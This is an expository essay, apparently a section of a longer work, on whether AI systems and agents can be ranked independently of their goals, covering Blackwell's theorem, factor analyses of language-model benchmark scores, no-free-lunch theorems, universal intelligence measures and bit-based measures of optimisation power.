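Dividing each score by its goal's ceiling also doesn't settle how much each goal matters. In an average, it gives extra weight to goals with low ceilings, which can reverse a ranking. If one robot scores 0.9 for room 2 and 0.1 for room 5, and another scores 0.7 and 0.2, the first has the higher raw average, 0.5 against 0.45. After we divide by the ceilings, 1.0 for room 2 and 0.4 for room 5, the second has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.575. Normalising never creates or removes dominance, because it doesn't change the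 order within each goal.

Differences in difficulty strongly affect AI models' scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the variance in scores of more than 4,000 open language models on six *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test questions. The choice of benchmark alone accounted for 43% of the variance, compared with 9% for the contributor who submitted the model and 4% for its architecture. A score of 40% therefore means little unless we know which benchmark it came from.

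### Better information and Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell studied a case in which one ranking holds for every goal. He compared *experiments*, which are sources of information about the state of the world, such as sensors. A decision problem consists of possible actions and a payoff for each action in each state. One source is a *garbling* of another if we can produce its readings by adding random noise to the other's readings, without looking at the world again. Blackwell's theorem is that source X is at least as good as source Y for every decision problem exactly when Y is a garbling of X. "At least as good" means that every Bayesian decision maker, who updates probabilities correctly and then picks the best action, can expect at least as much utility with X as with Y (QuantEcon, *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*). In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*,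 Blackwell (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with showing that two such ways of comparing experiments agree when there are finitely many outcomes, and gives a new proof that removes this restriction.

Suppose a sensor reports whether a door is open or shut and is right 90% of the time in both cases. A loose wire then flips one reading in eight at random. The robot now gets a correct reading with probability

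$$0.9\times\tfrac{7}{8}+0.1\times\tfrac{1}{8}=0.8$$

so the loose wire has turned a 90% sensor into an 80% one. Anybody with the 90% sensor could do the same on purpose, by flipping one reading in eight and then acting as the owner of the 80% sensor would. So the 80% sensor can't be better for any goal. It can be equally good. If the door is open on 95% of days and the robot only has to guess whether it is open, the robot should guess "open" whatever either sensor reports, and it will be right 95% of the time with both.

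The converse also holds. If Y is not a garbling of X, Y is better than X for some decision problem, even if Y makes more mistakes. For example, suppose a third sensor always reports "shut" when the door is shut but also reports "shut" 40% of the time when it is open. If the door is open half the time, this sensor is right 80% of the time. Adding noise to the 90% sensor cannot produce this one, because the third sensor's "open" is always correct, while either reading of the 90% sensor can be wrong.

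Now suppose the penalty is 100 for driving up to a shut door and 1 for taking a needless detour. When the 90% sensor reads "open", the door is still shut 10% of the time, so the robot should always take the detour. The detour is needless half the time, so the average penalty is 0.5. With the third sensor, the robot can safely drive on after "open", and its average penalty is 0.2. If both mistakes have a penalty of 1, the 90% sensor is better again, at 0.1 against 0.2. Each sensor is better for one set of penalties, so the two are incomparable, which their percentages of correct readings don't show.

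More information sources can be ranked against each other when the ranking only has to hold for a smaller set of decision problems. *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022) studies a class that includes problems where higher states call for higher actions, as when a robot should brake harder the more people are in the corridor. It characterises when a source with two possible readings is more informative than another source for every decision maker with preferences in that class, which gives a ranking over a restricted set of goals.

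Blackwell's theorem ranks sources of information, assuming a decision maker that picks the best action after every reading, with no limit on time or computation. It doesn't rank how well decision makers use information. If two robots plan perfectly and differ only in their sensors, and one sensor is a garbling of the other, the robot with the better sensor does at least as well for every goal. Real planners may fail to benefit from better information. For example, a detailed floor plan is at least as informative as a rough sketch traced from it, but a planner with two seconds to think might finish its search on the sketch and run out of time on the floor plan.

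### A single underlying ability

Another condition for a goal-independent ranking comes from the design of psychological tests. In a one-dimensional item response model, each test-taker i has a single ability θ, and the probability of success on item j is

$$\Pr(i \text{ succeeds on } j)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a > 0 is its slope, which measures how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function σ rises steadily from 0 to 1, so a test-taker with more ability has a better chance on every item, and the order of test-takers is the same for all items. To apply the model to mechanisms, we treat mechanisms as the test-takers and goals as the items.

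In Rasch's model, all items have the same slope, which we can set to 1. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and their logarithm is θ − b, the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. When we subtract one test-taker's log-odds from another's, the difficulty cancels, so the difference is the same on every item. If A has ability 2 and B has ability 1, they succeed 73% and 50% of the time on an item of difficulty 1, a gap of 23 points. On an easy item of difficulty −2, they succeed 98% and 95% of the time, a gap of 3 points. A's odds are 2.7 times B's on both items. Dividing each success rate by the best achievable score would not produce this constant ratio, because that score is essentially 100% on both items. If the slopes differ from item to item, the more able test-taker still has higher odds on every item, but the gap in log-odds varies.

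Dominance is a weaker condition than fitting a one-dimensional model. P dominates Q, but the gap in their log-odds is 0.98 for room 1, 0.54 for room 2, zero for room 3 and 1.39 for room 4. Rasch's model requires the same gap for every room. A one-dimensional model with unequal slopes allows the gap to vary, but it cannot produce a tie for one room and a gap for the others. P and S don't fit a one-dimensional model either, because their order reverses between rooms.

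### How well one dimension fits AI models

Ho and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to AI models, with a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. They used average scores on whole benchmarks, whereas item response theory uses answers to single questions. A benchmark score can stand for J(M, g) if the prompt gives the model the goal of answering the questions correctly and the model adopts it. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would stretching the scale and adjusting the slopes to match. They therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Only differences in capability are meaningful on this scale.

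The equation fits well, though far from perfectly. Its average R², the share of the variance in scores it explains, is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues apparently tested the equation on the same scores they used to fit it, which tends to inflate R².

Other researchers have used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that would explain the correlations between benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 language models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%, though a comparison with random data would justify keeping up to three. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Zhu analysed 96 model configurations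 on twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot, and the same kind of comparison supported only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first explained 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share.

Zhu's benchmarks have an average rank correlation of 0.79, which makes dominance much more common than it would be if scores were unrelated. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of benchmarks is correlated that strongly, one model would beat the other on all twelve benchmarks in roughly two out of five randomly chosen pairs of models, compared with one in 2,048 for unrelated scores. This is a rough calculation, and most of the dominance comes from pairs that are far apart in ability.

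Some studies find more than one factor. Zhu reports that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and notes that the number depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data. The *ADELE technical blog* instead attributes such conflicting results to studies not meeting the preconditions for factor analysis, such as using tests that cover most of the relevant abilities.

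Zhu tested this more directly by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. That gain appeared with linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. So one number captures most of what these benchmarks show about a model, and there is modest evidence for using more than one.

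### What the common factor might be

A strong common factor doesn't show that models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so comparing old models with new ones raises the correlations. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variance in the first factor. Removing the effect of date from each benchmark lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range includes no drop. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are also better trained.

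Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor largely stands in for a model's number of parameters. According to Zhu, correcting for size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's test items from 0.64 to 0.48, which still leaves considerable agreement. Even if size explained all of it, larger models would still dominate smaller ones on these benchmarks, but we would have less reason to expect that ranking to extend to goals that benefit little from size.

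Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. A model that leads on existing benchmarks will probably lead on a new goal too in the deep world, but in the contingent world it will lead only if its developers also worked on something close to that goal.

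The article suggests testing for the difference with an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks the common factor over time. On four benchmarks, the first component accounts for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The drop would fit growing specialisation, but the later group has just four models, which Krakauer grants is too few to confirm a second factor.

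### Where the rankings cross

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank a randomly chosen pair of models in opposite orders a little less than a quarter of the time.

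Some of these reversals are systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimised for different things. Epoch AI describes a similar pattern, the "Claudiness" of its title. Models that score high on this second component tend to be strong at agentic tasks, which involve many steps and the use of tools, and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. The component is borderline by the usual statistical test, but it matches what people generally take to be Anthropic's priorities.

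Reversals are most likely between models of similar overall ability. The ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of one another. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a gap of that size changes scores by at most 5 percentage points, so even a slight specialisation can outweigh it. Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they separated a general factor from factors specific to each benchmark. When they ranked models by the general factor alone, about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A general ranking is therefore less useful for choosing between the leading models than for comparing a new model with an old one.

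Training can also improve some abilities while worsening others. After allowing for the general factor, Hardy and colleagues found that one form of training was associated with better instruction-following but worse results on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own domain. Such models resemble S, which has the lowest average of the three robots when the rooms count equally but is the best choice for room 1.

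The clearest reversals appear when people take the tests too. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single index can produce both orders. The paper instead models each test-taker with four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). Every ability has a positive weight on every benchmark, so a test-taker who is at least as strong in all four must do at least as well on every benchmark. If there were only one ability, any two test-takers could be compared in this way.

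The model with four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than the single index did. But only 6% of the pairs of test-taker and benchmark have scores, and the fit needed extra assumptions to reach a stable solution. One assumption was that a committee of experts is at least as good as one of its members in every ability, so the committee dominates the member by assumption. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. Under both placements, the best models of late August 2026 were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge but behind human experts at abstract puzzles, so neither the models nor the experts dominated.

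## Can one ranking hold for every possible goal?

If one ranking of robots held for every possible goal, a buyer could choose a robot without knowing what errands it would run. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out such a ranking for searchers that cannot read their own goals. People sometimes cite the theorem to argue that no competence is general, but it does not cover systems that can read their goals.

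### The no-free-lunch theorem

An *objective function* gives each point in a set a value, and a search method tries to find a point with a high value. It chooses each new point based on the points it has already tried and their values, and never tries the same point twice. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that if there are finitely many points and possible values, all such methods do equally well on average over all possible objective functions. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that this holds after any number of tries and for any measure of performance that depends only on the values found. So a method that moves towards higher values will, on average, find the highest one no sooner than a method that moves towards lower values.

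The smallest case has two points, each with a value of 0 or 1. There are four possible functions, written here with the first point's value first: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A searcher that has one try and picks the first point finds 0, 0, 1 and 1 across the four functions, an average of 0.5. Picking the second point gives 0, 1, 0 and 1, which also averages 0.5.

If we remove the function (0, 1), the first point has the values 0, 1 and 1 in the remaining functions, so trying it first gives an average value of 2/3. The second point has the values 0, 0 and 1, so trying that one first gives an average of 1/3.

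Even with more points, a clever method gains no advantage from what it has already seen when its results are averaged over all possible functions. Across those functions, every combination of values at the untried points occurs equally often, whatever the searcher has found so far. For example, among the functions that have the value 1 at ten neighbouring points, half have the value 0 at the next neighbour.

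A later version of the theorem gives the exact condition for a tie. A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if rearranging any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. All search methods tie on average exactly when the set is closed under permutation and each function in it is equally likely. Removing (0, 1) broke the tie because swapping the two values of (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which is no longer in the set. If we remove (0, 0) instead, the set is still closed, and the average value is 2/3 at either point.

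Igel and Toussaint extend this to functions with unequal probabilities. The methods then tie exactly when any two functions that contain the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely. In the two-point case, (0, 1) and (1, 0) must have the same probability, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) can each have any probability. When the condition fails, two methods will differ on at least one measure of performance, though they may still tie on the measure we care about.

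Few sets of functions are closed under permutation. By Igel and Toussaint's counting formula, when functions take two possible values, 7 of the 15 non-empty sets are closed for two points, 15 of 255 for three points and 31 of 65,535 for four. That count treats all sets alike, and the problems people care about might be concentrated in the rare closed ones. Igel and Toussaint therefore show that ordinary assumptions about a problem lead to sets that are not closed. Suppose the temperature along a corridor never jumps from its lowest to its highest value between neighbouring spots. Rearranging the temperatures could put those two values side by side, so the set of possible temperature patterns is not closed. Some method therefore has an advantage on that set, but we can't tell from this which method it is or how large the advantage is.

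### Searching for a goal and reading it

The theorem covers *black-box* search, in which the searcher learns about its objective only by evaluating points, but a system with a stored goal can also read the goal.

Suppose the delivery robot has one parcel and exactly one of the four rooms will accept it. There are four possible objective functions, each with a 1 for one room and 0 for the others. The set is closed under permutation, so the theorem applies if we suppose that each function is equally likely. A black-box robot goes from room to room until somebody takes the parcel. According to a formula that Igel and Toussaint report, finding one of n satisfactory points among N takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) tries on average, whatever the method. Here N = 4 and n = 1, so every order of visiting the rooms takes 2.5 tries on average.

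The planner reads the number 3 in its destination cell and drives to room 3. It needs only one try, whichever goal in the set it is given. In a building with a thousand rooms it would still need one, while the black-box robot would need about 500. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the planner's first choice depends on the objective function in a way that the theorem excludes.

Reading the goal helps only if the system knows how the goal relates to the world. If the robot reads "room 3" but has no map, and the numbers could be on the four doors in any order, it again needs an average of 2.5 tries. Not knowing how the goal relates to the world can therefore produce the same tie as not knowing the goal.

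Given an accurate world model and unlimited computing power, the same mechanism could rank first for almost every goal, even though all black-box searchers tie. It would calculate the expected score of every available plan against its stored goal and carry out the best one. No mechanism with the same information and the same body could have a higher expected score. The exceptions are goals about how the system thinks, such as reaching room 3 without planning.

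Real systems run into limits on computation instead. Suppose the robot's goal is to open a safe, and it can read the program that controls the lock. The program determines exactly which combinations work, so the robot can check any combination without touching the dial, but it may have no better method than checking them one by one. With 40 binary digits, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and at a million checks per second the search could take almost 13 days. Each extra digit doubles the time. The same robot can plan a route to room 3 in a moment. Two planners with limited time may also rely on different shortcuts, each suited to different goals, and then their ranking depends on the goal.

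Storage also limits which goals a system can have. If 100 yes-or-no events can happen in a day, there are 2^100 possible days, and a goal that scores each of them 0 or 1 without any pattern takes 2^100 bits to write down. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) note in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that almost all functions are nearly patternless in this sense. An average over all functions is therefore mostly an average over goals that no system could store.

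The theorem partly supports the claim that a system's competence must belong to particular goals, but only for black-box searchers. When its condition holds, all such searchers perform equally well on average, so one can do better than another on some goals only by doing worse on others, and none can dominate. This doesn't apply to a system that can read its goal, as the planner with four rooms shows. The theorem also concerns only ranking. It doesn't address replaceability, which is whether a planner still works well after somebody changes the number in its cell.

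An argument from limited computing and specialised shortcuts would be more relevant, but the no-free-lunch theorem gives no estimate of how much they matter.

### Universal intelligence

Averaging with equal weights produces a tie among black-box searchers, so one might try unequal weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose a set of weights that covers every computable environment. They informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then have to decide how the agent learns its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal. Explaining the goal in words would demand too much of the agent, since even a dog doesn't understand such explanations well.

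They settle on a *reward*, a number that tells the agent how good its present situation is. The agent always has the goal of collecting as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it. An "environment" in this framework therefore includes the task as well as the surroundings. The agent has to discover the task from its rewards and other observations, so its position is closer to the black-box searcher's than to the planner's. The measure is

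$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), as in Taylor's formula, is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ. This is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on some chosen *reference machine*, an idealised general-purpose computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

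Legg and Hutter can't weight the environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 relies on this principle. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the four numbers and continues with 58. If simple environments get more weight, agents that use Occam's razor well will tend to score higher.

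By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one, and Deep Blue does badly in nearly all others. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score below a simple program that keeps a table of what it has observed and done, and usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward. These arguments are informal, since nobody can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

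The weights have also drawn objections. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decision making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits.

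### Dependence on the reference machine

The choice of reference machine can greatly affect the ranking. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program of fixed length can make one machine imitate another. That constant hardly matters when measuring the complexity of long strings, but K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100.

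Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this freedom to reverse the ranking. AIXI, the theoretical agent described earlier, has the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. But an environment can give no reward forever after the first action AIXI takes, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. If the weights give this environment 99% of the total and share the remaining 1% among all computable environments, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some choice of machine gives it almost the highest possible score.

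Leike and Hutter accept that we should regard these machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. We could require that the machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but then we would have to choose the standard machine. The requirement also might not exclude many unnatural machines. One of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes AIXI follow a fixed policy as long as it expects that policy to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. The machine in this construction needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the program the ordinary machine needs to imitate it is longer mainly when the policy is complicated.

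Even with a fixed machine, a high score doesn't require an ability to adapt. In Leike and Hutter's version of the measure, later rewards count for less, and those after some step k hardly matter. A table listing what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise during the first k steps would therefore score almost as well as AIXI. The table would be enormous, but like a memorised route, it would only store actions worked out in advance.

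Dropping the weights and looking for dominance doesn't help. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. If two agents act differently after the same history, one environment can produce that history and then give the maximum reward forever if the agent acts as the first one would, and nothing otherwise. A second environment can produce the same history and reverse these rewards, so each agent does better than the other in one of the two environments.

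The proof depends on the agent not knowing in advance which action will achieve its goal. A planner that can read its goal turns left at the first junction when the goal is to turn left there, and right when the goal is to turn right, so it can do well in both cases. An agent that has to find out by acting must get one of them wrong.

### How much simple goals help a searcher

Weights based on simplicity break the tie between black-box searchers. Everitt and colleagues study search under the *universal distribution*, which gives an objective function f a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K(f). They consider functions that are 1 at a single point, the "needle", and 0 everywhere else. If the needle is at the first point, a short program can describe the function however many points there are. For most other positions, the program also has to specify where the needle is, which takes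 about 20 bits if there are a million points. These functions have the same values in different arrangements but different probabilities, so the condition for a tie fails once the search space is large enough.

The advantage is small in one respect, though. Everitt and colleagues prove that, whatever the method, the expected number of tries needed to find the highest value still grows in proportion to the number of points. This is because needle functions are simple. Describing one on a million points takes about 20 bits, while a patternless function of zeros and ones would need a million. The number of possible needles also grows with the space, so their combined probability never falls below some fixed constant. If that constant were one in a thousand, a searcher would need at least 500 tries on average for a million points, and at least 500,000 for a billion.

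They also give a more general argument for computable search methods. A short program can simulate any such method on every function and output the function on which the method does worst. That function is therefore simple enough to have a substantial probability, however large the search space is.

Everitt and colleagues warn against overinterpreting these results, because the constants may be tiny. For a method whose description is 100 bits long, the constant in the general argument is on the order of 2^−100. One method could therefore be far faster than another in practice, even though the time for both grows in proportion to the number of points.

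Needle functions are hard only for a searcher that can't read them. "Deliver to room 734,201" is a needle function over the rooms of a gigantic building, but it is about as easy a goal as one could give a planner with a map. A goal's simplicity is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a black-box searcher, and that difficulty is a poor guide to how hard the goal is for a planner.

### Environments as voters

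Alexander tries to compare agents without adding up their rewards. He treats each environment as a voter that prefers whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, and he considers only deterministic agents and environments.

Simple majority voting can go round in circles. Suppose three environments rank three agents in the orders A, B, C; then B, C, A; then C, A, B. Two environments out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Alexander instead decides each comparison with an *ultrafilter*, which is a list of the sets of environments that count as winning blocs. It has to satisfy four conditions:

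- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- Adding environments to a winning bloc gives another winning bloc.
- For every set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning bloc.
- The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.

The last condition prevents circular rankings. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C throughout their overlap, which is also a winning bloc. With finitely many environments, taking overlaps eventually leaves a single environment whose result decides every comparison. With infinitely many, a *free* ultrafilter avoids this, because no single environment is a winning bloc. Any two agents are then either ranked or tied, and the order is consistent across all agents.

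Alexander proves several theorems about such rankings, including one about teams. The team of A and B looks at its first observation, a whole number, and behaves as A for the rest of the run if the number is even and as B if it is odd. If A ranks above A′ and B ranks above B′, then the team of A and B ranks above the team of A′ and B′.

This holds because either the environments with an even first observation or those with an odd one form a winning bloc. If the even ones do, their overlap with the environments in which A beats A′ is also a winning bloc. In that overlap, the first team behaves exactly like A and the second exactly like A′, so the first team wins. The same argument covers the odd case, with B and B′ in place of A and A′.

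The theorem depends on ignoring how much an agent wins by. If margins counted, A could beat A′ overall by doing far better in odd environments, despite doing slightly worse in even ones, and B could beat B′ with the reverse pattern. The team, using A in even environments and B in odd ones, would then lose to the team of A′ and B′ in every environment. Alexander defends ignoring margins by arguing that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 gives an equivalent environment, so the size of a win has no fixed meaning.

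The same reasoning shows a weakness of the method. A team always ties with one of its members, because only the even or only the odd environments matter. The robot that combined S's route with P's planning dominated both S and P, but a comparison like Alexander's would rank it equal to one of them.

A ranking may also fail to carry over when we change the formal framework. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, compare four frameworks that differ in whether agents, environments or both can involve chance. They show that a ranking carries over if we can translate agents and environments between two frameworks while preserving which agent does better. When rewards are whole numbers, no two of the four frameworks allow such translations in both directions. Alexander and Pedersen don't know whether this also holds when rewards can be fractions.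 The rankings might still agree without such translations.

Nobody can use Alexander's method to settle a disputed comparison, because mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but cannot exhibit one. Different ultrafilters also give different rankings. A ranks above B under all of them only if A earns more in all but finitely many of the environments on the list. If the list contains every computable environment, this never happens. For any two agents that act differently after the same history, we can vary Leike and Hutter's construction, for instance by changing what the agent observes later, to get infinitely many environments where the first agent earns more and infinitely many where the second does. Some free ultrafilters therefore rank the first agent higher, and others rank the second higher.

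## Can the amount of optimisation be measured without reference to the goal?

If there were a unit of optimisation that meant the same for every goal, we could compare a delivery robot with a chess program without weighting goals or environments. Claude Shannon found such a unit for information, the bit, which measures how much a message reduces its receiver's uncertainty, whatever the message is about. The best-known proposal for measuring optimisation also uses bits, but its scores depend heavily on the goal.

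### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the proposal in two blog posts in 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. We take all the outcomes that could have occurred and find the share that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, by the system's own preferences. *Optimisation power* is the number of times we would have to halve the whole set to get down to that share:

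$$OP(x)=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}$$

An optimiser that can hit a one-in-a-million target has about 20 bits.

Suppose the delivery robot's building has 1,024 rooms, and a parcel left to chance is equally likely to end up in any of them. The robot's planner has a perfect map and always achieves its goal.

| Goal | Rooms that satisfy it | Optimisation power |
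|---|---|---|
| Deliver to room 734 | 1 | 10 bits |
| Deliver to any of the four rooms on the top landing | 4 | 8 bits |
| Deliver to any room on the north side | 512 | 1 bit |

The planner uses the same map and search routine for all three goals and succeeds every time. Its score falls from 10 bits to 1 only because the target gets larger. The score measures how small a target set, in Flint's sense, the system reaches, and the goal determines the size of that set.

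When an action can lead to several outcomes, we can average their scores. Suppose a worse planner takes the parcel to room 734 on 80% of trips and to a wrong room on the rest. A failed trip scores 0 bits, because every outcome is at least as good as a failure, so the average is 8 bits. A perfect planner aiming for the top landing gets the same score.

The score also depends on how much we count as one outcome. If the robot has to take ten parcels to ten named rooms, there are 1,024^10 possible results, and delivering them all correctly scores 100 bits. Yudkowsky describes a similar ambiguity with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers optimised once, when they wrote the program, but the program optimises every game separately.

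### The ordering and the baseline

To compute a score, we need a preference ordering over the outcomes and a *baseline*, which gives the probability each outcome would have without the optimisation. In the example, the baseline made all the rooms equally likely.

Changing the ordering can change the score. If room 734 is the worst place for the parcel, a delivery there scores 0 bits instead of 10. Whichever room a parcel ends up in, some ordering puts that room first, so even a robot that drives at random scores 10 bits for some goal. Yudkowsky considers a similar case, in which 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string that some mind might have wanted. He answers that we should suppose such a preference exists only if this shortens our description of events. Naming one string as the target takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the flips, so supposing that preference doesn't shorten the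 description. But if the robot goes to room 734 on 100 trips, naming that room as its target takes 10 bits, while reporting the room for each trip would take 1,000.

The score depends just as much on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a *default distribution*, which can represent what we think would happen if the system did nothing. The discussion below the article includes the example of a robot that tidies a room. Tidying the room scores 11 bits if it would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, but the same work scores only 1 bit if a cleaner comes on half of all days.

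Treating all conceivable outcomes as equally likely doesn't avoid the choice, because we still have to decide which outcomes to list. One commenter imagines adding countless outcomes that break the laws of physics. If we added 1,024 impossible parcel locations to the example, all three scores in the table would rise by one bit.

Another commenter objects that the measure doesn't account for how hard an outcome is to bring about. If one button produces the best possible world and the button next to it produces a taco, pressing the first scores vastly more, even though both are equally easy to press. A better baseline would help, since it could reflect that tacos are easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. But the commenter thinks finding the right baseline is essentially the whole problem of working out which tasks are hard.

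The baseline describes the room without the robot, so knowing more about the robot needn't change it. This addresses the worry that the baseline makes optimisation subjective, since somebody who knew exactly what the robot would do would never be surprised by a tidy room. We could even find the baseline by experiment, by setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in it only once. This works for a robot that we can easily remove, but it is less clear what to remove when a person builds a car with tools and knowledge that other people produced.

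Optimisation power also doesn't measure effort, so exhaustive search would score as well as a clever method that finds the same outcome. Yudkowsky therefore suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. By that standard evolution is stupid, because it needed millions of species and vast amounts of time. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* argues that the score already includes resources such as computing time and memory. That seems right when resource use affects the outcome, as when a robot computes for so long that the parcel arrives late, but not when two robots deliver on time and one used a thousand times more electricity.

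### Using utilities instead of an ordering

An ordering ranks outcomes but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) shows why this is a problem when outcomes depend on chance. One agent might get the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while another gets a mixture of the second and fourth best. An ordering alone can't generally rank these two agents. We could use the bits as values and average them, but then we would be maximising an expected reward again, which casts some doubt on how useful an ordering is without numbers.

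Averaging bits can also rank systems wrongly. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A cautious robot always gets the middle one, for an expected utility of 3. A reckless robot gets the worst or the best with equal probability, for an expected utility of 2. The worst outcome is worth 0 bits, the middle one log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, and the best log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The reckless robot therefore averages 0.79 bits, more than the cautious robot's 0.58, even though its expected utility is lower.

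A measure that uses utilities must allow for their arbitrary scale and zero point. The researcher Alex Altair ran into this problem when he tried to define optimisation by how fast utility grows relative to its present level. If expected utility rises from 10 to 12, it grows by 20%. If we add 90 to every utility, which changes no preference, the same improvement is a rise from 100 to 102, or only 2%.

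*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each outcome's utility by how far it exceeds the worst outcome's. The score is the share of the baseline's average excess that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, converted to bits. If three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best contributes 4/7 of the average, so reaching it scores log₂(7/4), or about 0.81 bits. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the score.

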